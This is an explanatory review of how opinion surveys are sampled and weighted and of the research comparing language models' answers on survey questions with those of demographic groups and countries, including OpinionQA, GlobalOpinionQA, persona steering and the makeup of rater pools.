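# Demographic skew in opinion data and the viewpoints language models under-represent

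## How opinion surveys are built and where models meet them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text on matters of opinion as well as fact. To find out whose opinions that text resembles, researchers give a model the multiple-choice questions from a public opinion survey and compare its answers with people's answers. An opinion distribution is the share of answers to a question that falls on each option. Researchers compare the model's distribution with that of a population or a demographic group, meaning people who share a recorded trait such as age band, income band, religion or party.

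Many of these studies find that models fit some groups' opinions worse than others', and researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the people and texts that supplied the data, some the training method, and some the test. Others think that matching demographic groups is the wrong aim. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know how a survey produces its numbers and where researchers use those numbers to train or test models.

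### What the surveys were for

These surveys were designed to produce estimates for whole populations and for the demographic and economic groups within them. The American Community Survey is the plainest example because it asks about people's circumstances, not their opinions. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *American Community Survey (ACS)*, it has run since 2005 and covers more than 40 topics, including education, employment, income and housing. Officials use it to plan roads and schools and to guide the distribution of government money. The Bureau samples about 295,000 addresses a month. Opinion pollsters use the results as a reference for the makeup of the population, such as the share of adults who are women under 30 without a degree.

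NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey since 1972 to follow trends in what American adults think and do. NORC's *About the GSS* lists civil liberties, crime, morality and national spending among the survey's topics. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, runs the American Trends Panel, a group of randomly recruited adults who answer a series of questionnaires. Pew calls each round a wave.

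For other countries, the usual source is the World Values Survey. Academics started it in 1981 and have since run it in more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. The survey has had to relax its standards to fit local budgets. Under the rules for the waves up to 2008, reproduced in IHSN's *World Values Survey Official Aggregate 1981-2008* (2013), national teams were expected to complete at least 1,000 interviews per country. A fully random sample was preferred, but teams could instead fill quotas, such as set numbers of men and women, within small, randomly chosen areas.

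### From a population to a sample

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pollsters learned the value of this from a failure in 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal responses and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide. Roosevelt carried every state but two. Goel, Obeng and Rothschild recall in *Online, Opt-in Surveys* that the magazine had polled mostly its own subscribers and people with cars and telephones, while George Gallup and others did reasonably well with far smaller samples that looked more like the electorate.

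A convenience sample takes whoever is easy to reach. *How to Run Surveys* (Stantcheva, 2022) gives university students and conference participants as examples, and places workers on online task platforms somewhere between these and commercial panels that recruit to quotas. Because nobody knows a given person's chance of ending up in a convenience sample, *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2022) warns against attaching an ordinary margin of error to one.

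Pollsters can select people at random, but they can't make them answer. Nonresponse, the failure of selected people to take part, is now very high even in good surveys. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) shows where people drop out. For the wave of August 2026, the response rate to the recruitment surveys was 12%. Of the people Pew then invited to the panel, 74% agreed to join, and 40% of those were still active when the wave began. Of the panelists sampled for the wave, 92% completed it. Multiplying these four rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%.

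A survey with a 3% response rate can still be useful. The harm from nonresponse depends on whether the people who answer hold different views on the topic from those who don't. The two groups often differ in traits related to opinions, and pollsters try to correct for this by weighting the responses.

### Weights, and what they cannot do

A survey weight is a number that makes a respondent count for more or less, so that the weighted sample matches known population shares. In the simplest case, the weight for each member of a group is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the respondents.

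In a hypothetical survey of 3,750 people, one group makes up only 4% of respondents but 10% of the population. Within that group, 20% support a policy, compared with 70% of everyone else.

| | Respondents | Supporters | Weight | Weighted respondents | Weighted supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 150 | 30 | 2.5 | 375 | 75 |
| Everyone else | 3,600 | 2,520 | about 0.94 | 3,375 | 2,362.5 |
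| Total | 3,750 | 2,550 | | 3,750 | 2,437.5 |

The raw result is 2,550 out of 3,750, or 68% support. The sample included less than half of the group's proper share, which raised the national figure by three points. Weighting brings it back to 65%.

The estimate for the group itself is 20% both before and after weighting, because every member received the same weight, and it still rests on 150 people. The margin of error is how far a sample's result is likely to fall, by chance alone, from the result of asking everyone. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. Pollsters normally quote it for p = 50%, where it is widest, which gives 8 percentage points for 150 people and 1.6 for all 3,750.

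Weighting cannot shrink the 8-point margin of error, because counting a person two and a half times adds no information about anyone else. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) notes that weighting can enlarge the margin substantially. For example, the formula gives about 6.2 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later in Pew Research Center's August wave, but Pew reports 7.5. Large groups have much smaller margins, such as 2.8 points for the 1,513 Republicans and Republican leaners in Pew's June 2026 wave.

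Pollsters can estimate a small group's opinions more precisely by interviewing more of its members. Pew does this for non-Hispanic Asian adults by sampling every one of them on its panel. It then weights the group back down to its real share of the population so that the oversampling does not skew the national figure.

Real surveys weight on many traits at once, usually by a procedure called raking. The pollster adjusts the weights until the sexes are in proportion, then does the same for education groups. The second adjustment can upset the first, so the pollster repeats the process until every trait matches its target. Pew's targets now include age, education, race, religious affiliation, party and how people voted in 2024.

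Weighting assumes that the members of a group who answered resemble those who didn't. Where they don't, a weight of 2.5 multiplies the error. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested how well weighting corrects samples of online volunteers, comparing more than 30,000 interviews with 24 benchmark questions from high-quality federal surveys. Without weights the average error was 8.4 percentage points, and no method they tried brought it below 6. Samples of 8,000 were hardly more accurate than samples of 2,000. The choice of traits to weight on mattered more. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the standard demographics removed 1.4 points more error than the demographics alone.

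Goel and colleagues found a similar exercise more encouraging. They put 49 questions from the General Social Survey and Pew polls to about a thousand workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and adjusted the answers statistically. The median gap from the original surveys was 7 points, which is large but comparable to the gap between the General Social Survey and Pew themselves. When such surveys are used to grade a model, an error of a few points on a single question may be no larger than the difference between two respectable surveys. A consistent pattern over hundreds of questions is much harder to dismiss, unless the surveys are all biased in the same direction.

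### How a model is made

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early predictions are close to random. With each attempt, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until likely continuations such as "right" or "around" get high probability. This produces a base model, which only continues text.

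Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers, human preferences or rewards for good results. Preference data records which of several model responses a person preferred. A rater is a person who supplies these judgements or other labels. Anthropic (2026) says it trains its Claude models in this order, with pre-training for language followed by substantial post-training to produce an assistant that follows the company's written principles.

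A model's opinions can come from either pre-training or post-training. Pre-training text contains many arguments between people, and post-training rewards some ways of handling an argument over others. Together, the two stages shape the model's default answer, which is the one it gives when nobody has specified whose view to give.

### Three routes for opinion data

Researchers use public opinion data mostly to evaluate finished models, by asking them survey questions and comparing their answers with people's. The best-known test, OpinionQA, takes its questions from the American Trends Panel, and GlobalOpinionQA extends the idea to other countries. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) explains that multiple-choice surveys are popular because they are easy to encode, they yield distributions that researchers can compare directly, and large ones already exist.

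A person gives one answer to a survey question, but a model can give a distribution over all the options. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) names two main ways to obtain it. Researchers either read off the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next word, or ask it to state the percentages. Others ask the same question many times and count the answers; *Beyond Marginal Distributions* drew 500 responses per question. Researchers often also steer the model by telling it in the prompt to answer as a member of a given group, which, like the other methods, leaves the model itself unchanged.

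Fine-tuning changes an existing model by training it further on survey answers, usually so that it can predict how a group would respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes SubPOP, a dataset for training models to predict the answer distributions of particular groups. The same survey can be used for both training and testing. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on aggregate World Values Survey answers from Germany and Mexico, then tested them on four other questions from the survey. They kept those four questions out of the training data because testing a model on answers it has already seen proves very little.

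Opinions also reach models through raters, often without anyone asking an opinion question. A rater who compares two responses about rent control is supposed to pick the more helpful one, but the rater's own view on rent control may well influence the choice. OpenAI lists AI trainers, employees, users and "red teamers" (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) among its sources of human feedback. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying it uses data-labelling services and paid contractors for its Claude 4 models. Pollsters would call such raters a convenience sample, because people who take a job or press a feedback button have no known chance of being selected.

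Published surveys are not the main source of an ordinary chatbot's opinions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The sources include crawled web pages, code, physical texts, text written by other models, user conversations and preference data. The list names no opinion survey, although its vague entry for private datasets could include one. News stories about polls are common on the open web, so the training text very probably includes some. These stories may help a model report what Republicans think about immigration, but that is different from shifting the answer it gives by default.

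If Pew reaches too few poor people, researchers know less exactly what poor people think, and so how far a model's answers are from theirs. The chatbot's own leanings come mainly from its training text, its raters and the way its developers trained it, not from the survey.

### Three ways to under-represent a view

A language model can under-represent a group's views in several ways that call for different remedies. Suppose a survey question offers three options on public spending (more, the same, less), and a group divides 60%, 30% and 10% among them. A model answering for this group can give a view the wrong share, give one typical answer for people who in fact disagree, or leave out a view altogether.

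An alignment score does not distinguish between these. It measures how close two opinion distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores below use the same distance as da Silva and colleagues, which is the average difference between the two distributions' running totals, taken at every ordered option except the last. The score is 1 minus this distance.

| | More | The same | Less | Alignment score |
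|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's real answers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1 |
| Wrong share | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Flattening | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| A missing view | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.925 |

The model that leaves out the views of a tenth of the group scores highest of the three. The arithmetic is correct, since omitting a view that few people hold can lower the score by only a few points. But this makes a high score poor evidence that a model represents minorities within a group.

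Pooling answers across groups also hides errors. Da Silva and colleagues construct three hypothetical models whose pooled answers match the population exactly. The first gives every group the same distribution, the second exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third has differences of the right size but assigns them to the wrong groups. The first model removes the differences between groups, but it need not be flattening in the sense used here, because each group may still contain a spread of answers.

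Missing views are the hardest to detect. If the questionnaire lists a view as an option, a careful reader of the full distribution will see that its share is zero. Otherwise, no score computed from that question can show that the view is missing, either from the model or from the respondents.

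## The evidence that models fit some groups worse than others

The best-known evidence comes from OpinionQA, a test built from Pew's American Trends Panel. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 survey questions to nine language models and compared the results with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. All nine models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but researchers still use the method. They also still repeat the paper's most famous finding, that post-training moved models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans. The detailed figures support a more modest version of that finding.

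### How OpinionQA works

The questions come from 15 Pew polls run between 2017 and 2021 on subjects such as guns, privacy, family life, race and economic inequality. Because Pew records its respondents' demographics, Santurkar and colleagues could calculate a weighted opinion distribution for each age band, income band, party, religion and so on. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, of which four were base models and five were post-trained.

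The researchers gave each model one question at a time, with lettered options in Pew's original order, and calculated its opinion distribution from its next-word probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 45% to A, 27% to B, 12% to C, 6% to D and the remaining 10% to words that aren't options. Dividing each option's share by 90% gives an opinion distribution of 50%, 30%, 13% and 7%. The researchers handled "Refused" separately because it has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

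Their alignment score is the one from the public-spending example, averaged over questions:

alignment score = the average, over all questions, of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving everybody by one option counts as 1. The longest possible move is N − 1 options, so dividing W by N − 1 keeps the score between 0 and 1.

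The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart answers are. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would score better than one that always answered "not at all". A simpler measure that counted only how many answers differ would score both models the same.

Suppose 40% of a group answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all", while a model puts 99% on the first option and 1% on the second. As before, the distance comes from the gaps between the running totals.

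| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| The model | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| The group, running total | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The model, running total | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.99. Dividing by 3 gives 0.33, so the alignment score is 0.67. The model nearly always picks the group's most popular answer, but its score is a third below the maximum because 60% of the group chose other answers.

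### What the models' default answers matched

Each of the 60 groups was closer in its opinions to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The groups have some advantage in this comparison because each group's answers count towards the public's. That advantage is slight for small groups, though, and even they were closer to the public than every model.

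Santurkar and colleagues then scored each model against each group. The table shows some of their results for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, the newest post-trained model they tested.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 |
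| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Never married | 0.795 | 0.699 |
| Widowed | 0.777 | 0.694 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.792 | 0.701 |
| Mormon | 0.769 | 0.696 |

Davinci fitted poorer, less educated and politically moderate people best, and the other three base models showed much the same pattern. Text-davinci-003 fitted liberal, educated and wealthier people best. Santurkar and colleagues describe this reversal as a feature of OpenAI's post-trained models in general, but their figures show it clearly only in the two newest, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The older text-davinci-001 fitted every education level about equally well and the lowest income band slightly better than the highest. AI21's post-trained model still leaned the way a base model does. Post-training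 therefore doesn't always produce the reversal, which probably came from something in the way OpenAI trained its later models.

The scores for text-davinci-003 are lower than davinci's for every group in the table, including liberals, so it is also misleading to say that it moved towards liberals. The score fell by 0.053 for liberals and by 0.111 for very conservative people, leaving the newer model further from every group but closest to liberals. Its answers were also much more concentrated, so some researchers object that the pattern reflects entropy more than opinion.

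Many of the gaps between groups are small. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 for the lowest income band and 0.708 for the highest. On a question with four options, that difference of 0.016 is equivalent to about five people in a hundred choosing the neighbouring answer. The scores for men and women differed by 0.004. The political gap was larger, at 0.060 between liberal and very conservative people, which is equivalent to 18 people in a hundred choosing the neighbouring answer.

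Santurkar and colleagues name people over 65, widowed people and Mormons as groups that all the models fitted poorly. For the base models, the evidence on age is fairly strong, since people over 65 are a large group and davinci scored 0.025 lower for them than for people under 30. Widowed people are mostly old, so their low scores partly repeat the finding about age. In text-davinci-003 the age gap almost vanishes, at 0.002, but it rose to 0.017 when the researchers repeated the test with the options in random order, so the near-equality in the main results is unreliable.

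The finding about Mormons is weaker. They make up around 2% of American adults, so a poll of 2,500 people includes only about 50 of them. Chance variation in so small a sample tends to push the measured opinions away from any model's answers, which lowers the score even if the model fits Mormons in general well. Orthodox Christians, an even smaller group, scored lower than Mormons on both models in the table.

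### One answer for people who disagree

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden over 99% approval. No large group of Americans agrees that much on contentious subjects. To find out whose majority view the model was giving, Santurkar and colleagues artificially sharpened each political group's opinions so that nearly everyone held the group's most popular view. Text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened opinions of liberals and moderates much better than their real ones.

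The model often gave the answer most liberals would choose but left out the liberals who disagree, so whether it represents liberals depends on what "represents" means. A test that compared only each group's most common answer would miss this flattening.

The political lean also varied by subject. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group each model fitted best overall was also its best fit on 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the two models closest to liberals overall, were closest to conservatives on religion. An overall score can therefore be a poor guide to a model's answers on a particular issue.

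The multiple-choice test may also be a poor guide to conversation. Developers often train chatbots to avoid taking sides, but in this test text-davinci-003 put only about 2% of its probability on refusing, close to the 1.5% of people who refused. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the leanings they measured would appear in ordinary chat.

### What steering repaired

Santurkar and colleagues also steered the models towards 22 of the groups, on 500 questions that divide the groups sharply. They described each group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short autobiography, and as an instruction to pretend to belong to it. For each question they kept whichever version scored best. This makes steering look more effective than it would be in practice, since a user who doesn't already know a group's opinions can't tell which wording will work.

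Steering generally brought every model except ada, the smallest, closer to the groups' opinions. Most groups' scores rose by about the same amount, so the groups that had lower scores before steering usually still had lower scores afterward. After steering, AI21's post-trained model scored 0.882 for people who had not finished high school and 0.809 for atheists. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest remaining differences between groups, from 0.795 for Muslims to 0.828 for Asian Americans, and its scores for the highest and lowest income bands were almost identical. Text-davinci-003 scored between 0.732 and 0.773 for every group. Naming a group can change which answer a model favours, but it doesn't necessarily make the model distribute its answers the way the group's members do.

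### Gaps between countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, which includes other countries. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The paper tests only one model, a post-trained assistant from Anthropic.

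They used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average and ignores the order of the options. In its usual form, which runs from 0 to 1, the group and model in the worked example above would score about 0.39 instead of 0.67. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable, although the scores within each test can be used to rank groups or countries.

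The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, though, its answers were far from those in any of these countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans chose the economy, as did 49% of people in Turkey and 83% in Russia. The model was closest to the Americans here, but the gap of about 40 percentage points makes its answer hard to describe as American.

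Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. On average, its answers moved towards that country's, though some relied on stereotypes. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time, which largely left out the roughly 31% of both Americans and Russians who gave that answer. When asked to answer as a Russian would, it exaggerated Russian disapproval, answering "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and almost never "morally acceptable", the choice of 42% of Russians.

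Translating the questions was less effective than naming the country at making the model's answers resemble opinion there. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. In Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. A person who writes to such a model in Russian can't assume that its answers reflect opinion in Russia.

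Each country's figure is an average over everyone in it, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge, so GlobalOpinionQA can't show how well the model fits the groups within a country.

### Measurements on newer models

OpinionQA's main test examined a model's default answers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 usually tell the model which group to imitate or predict instead. They show what models can do when asked about a group, but not whose opinions models give unprompted.

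*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 45 models and 20 datasets, including OpinionQA. A model scores 100 if it predicts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than spreading its answers evenly over the options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

Hu and colleagues then asked five strong models to predict the answers of particular groups instead of whole populations. Scores fell most, by 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they are. They fell by about 5 points for political groups, 4.8 for religious affiliations and 4.5 for income groups, but only 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The researchers chose questions because groups differ a lot on them, so these losses are probably larger than usual. The losses may also reflect differences between people as much as weaknesses in the models. Religious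 practice divides opinion more sharply than gender does on many questions, which leaves a model more to get wrong.

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) also found that accuracy varied more with ideology than with race or gender. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, to predict how 20 groups, defined by ideology, race and gender, answered 84 policy questions in a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The average distance from the real answers was 0.090, on a normalised version of the Wasserstein distance. Compared with moderates, the distance was about 0.015 larger for conservative and very conservative people, and hardly different for liberals. Race and gender each changed it by only 0.001. However, the researchers divided race into just "white" and "non-white", so errors for Black, Hispanic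 and Asian Americans could cancel out within the second category.

*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that models trained to imitate Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters did consistently worse on centrist and right-wing profiles. The models also had trouble predicting neutral answers.

The newest models' answers can still be very far from public opinion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, chose between two positions on eight policy questions from South Korean national surveys. When GPT-6-sol wasn't told whom to answer for, its answers differed from the Korean public's by an average of 41 percentage points. On six of the eight questions, it gave the same answer nearly every time. Telling it that it was a Korean citizen only reduced the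 average difference to 39 points.

Jang and colleagues then had the models answer as 640 fictional Koreans, each with a sex, age, education, region and life story. GPT-6-sol's error fell to 31 points, and the other models' errors ranged from 23 to 31. Nearly all the improvement came from the demographic details, not from the life stories. GPT-6-sol's error was 33 points when it answered five Pew questions as American characters. On environmental regulation, every character took the position held by 61% of real Americans.

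The fictional Koreans also resembled one another too much. The original questionnaire asked for a first and second choice from a list. When given this questionnaire, two characters of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with only 4% to 8% for two real people who shared those traits.

GPT-6-sol was no better at telling which groups supported a policy more. Of 110 comparisons between groups, it got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51, and showed no difference in the rest. Many of the differences in the real data were small enough to be partly sampling noise, so this test is harsh. But noise doesn't fully explain the errors, since the model also did poorly on the 39 differences larger than five points, getting 14 right and 19 backwards.

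*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports a much better result. Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked them to predict how a particular group within that country answered. Among 382 group differences too large for sampling noise to explain easily, the models got the direction right 79% to 83% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. When they did predict a difference, its direction was right 87% to 88% of the time. Imam's company sells a rival system, which scored 84%, so he had little incentive to overstate Claude's accuracy.

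The two results are less contradictory than they look. Imam's models started from the correct national figure and only had to adjust it, while the models in the Korean study had to produce the whole distribution by answering as one character at a time. The studies also differed in country, questions and models, so comparing their results can't show how much each difference contributed.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the model is prompted. Gong and colleagues used the same questions to compare having GPT-4o-mini role-play a member of a group 20 times with having it directly state the group's percentages. The direct method came closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases, largely because the role-played answers were so often identical. A model may therefore contain a fair amount of information about how groups differ and still imitate their members badly.

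How a group is described also matters. In another part of the Korean study, the models played real participants in a 2017 poll about two nuclear reactors, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Where two groups differed by more than five points, the models usually identified the group that was more in favour of the reactors. This may be because party predicts views on nuclear power better than age or region does. However, the models' estimates for the groups were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

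None of these newer studies repeats OpinionQA's central measurement of how closely a model's default answers match those of each of 60 American groups. They give good reason to think that current models' answers still vary less than human opinion does, and that the models still do worst with religious and political groups. They do not establish whether the newest models' default answers are still closer to the views of wealthy Americans than to those of poor Americans. That gap was small even in 2023, and it had reversed between one generation of models and the next.

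### Why reviews of the evidence find a split

The wider literature is divided. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers, available before December 2024, that test language models with demographic information. Of these, 29% conclude that models are representative, 34% that they represent only some groups, and 31% that they are not representative (the review also gives this last figure as 32%). The rest reach no conclusion.

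Part of the split comes from what the papers measure and report. Of the papers with a positive conclusion, 30% give only an overall result and no breakdown by group, compared with 10% of those with a negative conclusion. If a model scores 0.90 for 90% of a population and 0.60 for the other 10%, its overall score is still 0.87.

Among the positive papers that consider race, 47% don't list the racial groups they studied, compared with 9% of the negative ones. Positive papers are also less likely to include smaller groups, and only 11% of them look beyond men and women when they study gender, compared with 22% of negative papers. It is easier to conclude that a model is representative when the target population is undefined. Papers that never define it reach a positive conclusion 45% of the time, compared with 22% for those that explicitly study the United States.

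Better reporting would not end the disagreement. Excluding every paper that lacks a breakdown by group would shift the balance, but going by the percentages in the review, about 43 positive papers and about 60 negative ones would remain. The link between thin reporting and positive conclusions also does not prove that the reporting caused them, because researchers who find a poor fit have an obvious reason to break the result down and look for the groups responsible.

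Some of the papers address different questions. Sen and colleagues include work on medical advice, hiring and hate speech as well as surveys, and only 23% of the papers simulate people. They also count a paper as positive if it reports a successful method for removing bias, which is compatible with another paper's finding that the model is unrepresentative without such a method. This may help explain why 63% of the papers that fine-tune a model are positive, against 24% of those that only prompt it to adopt a persona.

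Papers on the same subject can measure different things. Sen and colleagues contrast OpinionQA with work by Argyle and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that a steered GPT-3 could stand in for many groups of Americans. Argyle's team measured how strongly two yes-or-no answers correlate, such as the model's predicted vote and the person's real one. A model can do well on that measure by getting most individuals' votes right, and still do badly on OpinionQA's score if it gives every Democrat the same opinion on everything else.

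## The view that skewed samples are the cause

The most direct explanation for the gaps between groups is that models fail to reflect the views of people who are missing from the data. Those people could be missing from the surveys researchers use to tune and test models, from the pool of raters, or from the web text that makes up most of a model's training data. Each absence would affect a model differently, and some are much better documented than others.

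### What a survey leaves out

Questionnaires sort people into a few broad categories. Americans of Vietnamese, Indian and Korean descent usually appear in the results as "Asian", and a dentist and a billionaire can share the income band "$100,000 or more". A model tuned on these results learns one opinion distribution for everyone in a category. A test built from the same results can't show that the model misses differences within a category, because the test's correct answers use the same categories.

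Finer categories would create another problem, because a national poll reaches few members of any small group. A model tuned on the answers of the 50 or so Mormons in a typical Pew poll would learn the quirks of those 50 people.

Fixed answer options exclude some views even when the sample includes the people who hold them. Someone who wants the government to spend more on hospitals and less on everything else has no good answer to a question that offers only "more", "the same" and "less". That view is then missing from the data used to tune a model, and a test that uses the same options can't detect its absence. Respondents also alter their answers to sound respectable. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the American Trends Panel has had problems with this tendency, known as social desirability bias. If members of a group hide an unpopular view from pollsters, a model that expresses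 it will score worse even though it represents the group accurately.

Survey topics also limit which opinions get recorded, since large surveys mostly serve policy, economic planning and the study of elections. Peng and Yang (2025) report in *Recalibrating the Compass* that early attempts to simulate public opinion with language models focused on elections and party loyalty, partly because researchers could check the results against large American election surveys.

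In *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang (2025) tried to measure how much this reduces accuracy. They collected polls on 23 topics from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, where entertainment accounts for 70% of traffic, and asked models to predict how users had voted. Three models fine-tuned on SubPOP's survey data did worse than the ordinary chat versions of the same models. Llama 3 70B scored 0.805 with survey tuning and 0.844 without. A perfect score is 1, and predicting an even split of votes would score about 0.70.

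Mao and colleagues conclude that survey data, which lacks social context, makes models worse at predicting opinion outside surveys. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the survey-tuned models started from base models and lacked the general instruction-following training that the chat versions had received. The test asked for step-by-step reasoning and an answer in a fixed format, so lacking that training could by itself have lowered the survey-tuned models' scores. Social media polls also give an incomplete picture of opinion, because their voters are a convenience sample and Mao and colleagues discarded polls that an automatic toxicity filter scored highly, partly to remove very controversial subjects.

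### Why a representative sample gives a small group little weight

Even a sample that mirrors the population would not solve the problem. Such a sample suits estimates of national figures, but a group that makes up 10% of the population would supply only a tenth of the training signal.

Take the population from the earlier weighting example, in which 20% of a small group support a policy, compared with 70% of everyone else. A developer fine-tunes a model on individual answers without telling it which group each person belongs to. For every answer, the training program applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. If the small group supplies a tenth of the answers, 65% of all the answers are "support". When the model gives "support" a probability of q, the average penalty is

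−0.65 × log(q) − 0.35 × log(1 − q)

The training loss is lowest when the model gives the answer a probability of q = 0.65, so training pushes the model towards the national figure. That figure is 5 percentage points from the larger group's and 45 from the smaller group's. A different mix of respondents would change these gaps.

| Small group's share of the training data | Support in the trained model's answers | Distance from the larger group | Distance from the small group |
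|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 5 points | 45 points |
| 25% | 57.5% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |
| 50% | 45% | 25 points | 25 points |

The last row treats the two groups equally, but its estimate of national opinion is off by 20 points. When the groups disagree, no single answer can both treat them equally and estimate national opinion accurately.

A model that is told each respondent's group can learn 70% for one group and 20% for the other, instead of a compromise between them. The imbalance still matters because the model uses many of the same parameters for both groups. If a change to those parameters lowers the larger group's average penalty by 1 unit, it lowers the overall average as long as it raises the smaller group's by less than 9. The smaller group's figure is also less certain because it is based on fewer answers.

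Survey weights restore a group to its share of the population, so a group that is a tenth of the population is still a tenth of the weighted data. Oversampling a group, as Pew does with Asian adults, doesn't raise its influence on training once a developer applies the weights. The developer could instead count each group's distribution of answers as one training example, which would give all groups equal influence, but the figures for small groups would be noisier.

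Surveys are not the main source of an ordinary chatbot's opinions, but the same arithmetic applies to any training data in which some groups of people appear more than others, including raters' judgements and web pages.

### Who the raters are

The fullest public account of a rater pool is still *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves.

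| Age | Raters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 5 | 26.3% |
| 25–34 | 9 | 47.4% |
| 35–44 | 2 | 10.5% |
| 45–54 | 2 | 10.5% |
| 55–64 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 65 and over | 0 | 0% |

About three quarters of the 19 raters who replied were under 35, and none was 65 or over. If a fifth of a population is that old, a random draw of 19 people would include none of them only about 1.4% of the time. One or two older raters may have been among the 20 or so who didn't reply, but the pool was clearly young. It was also highly educated, since 17 of the 19 had a university degree and all had at least a school diploma. The sexes were nearly balanced. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%.

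The survey of raters had a flaw also found in opinion polls. Its published results list no category for South Asians, although Bangladeshis were one of the two largest nationalities. Some Bangladeshis were probably among the 53% who chose "Southeast Asian".

OpenAI's hiring process could also have narrowed the range of views. Candidates labelled sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own judgements, using a loose cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on many questions the training data recorded the opinion of whichever contractor was assigned. The researchers call the group "clearly not representative" of the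 people who would use their models.

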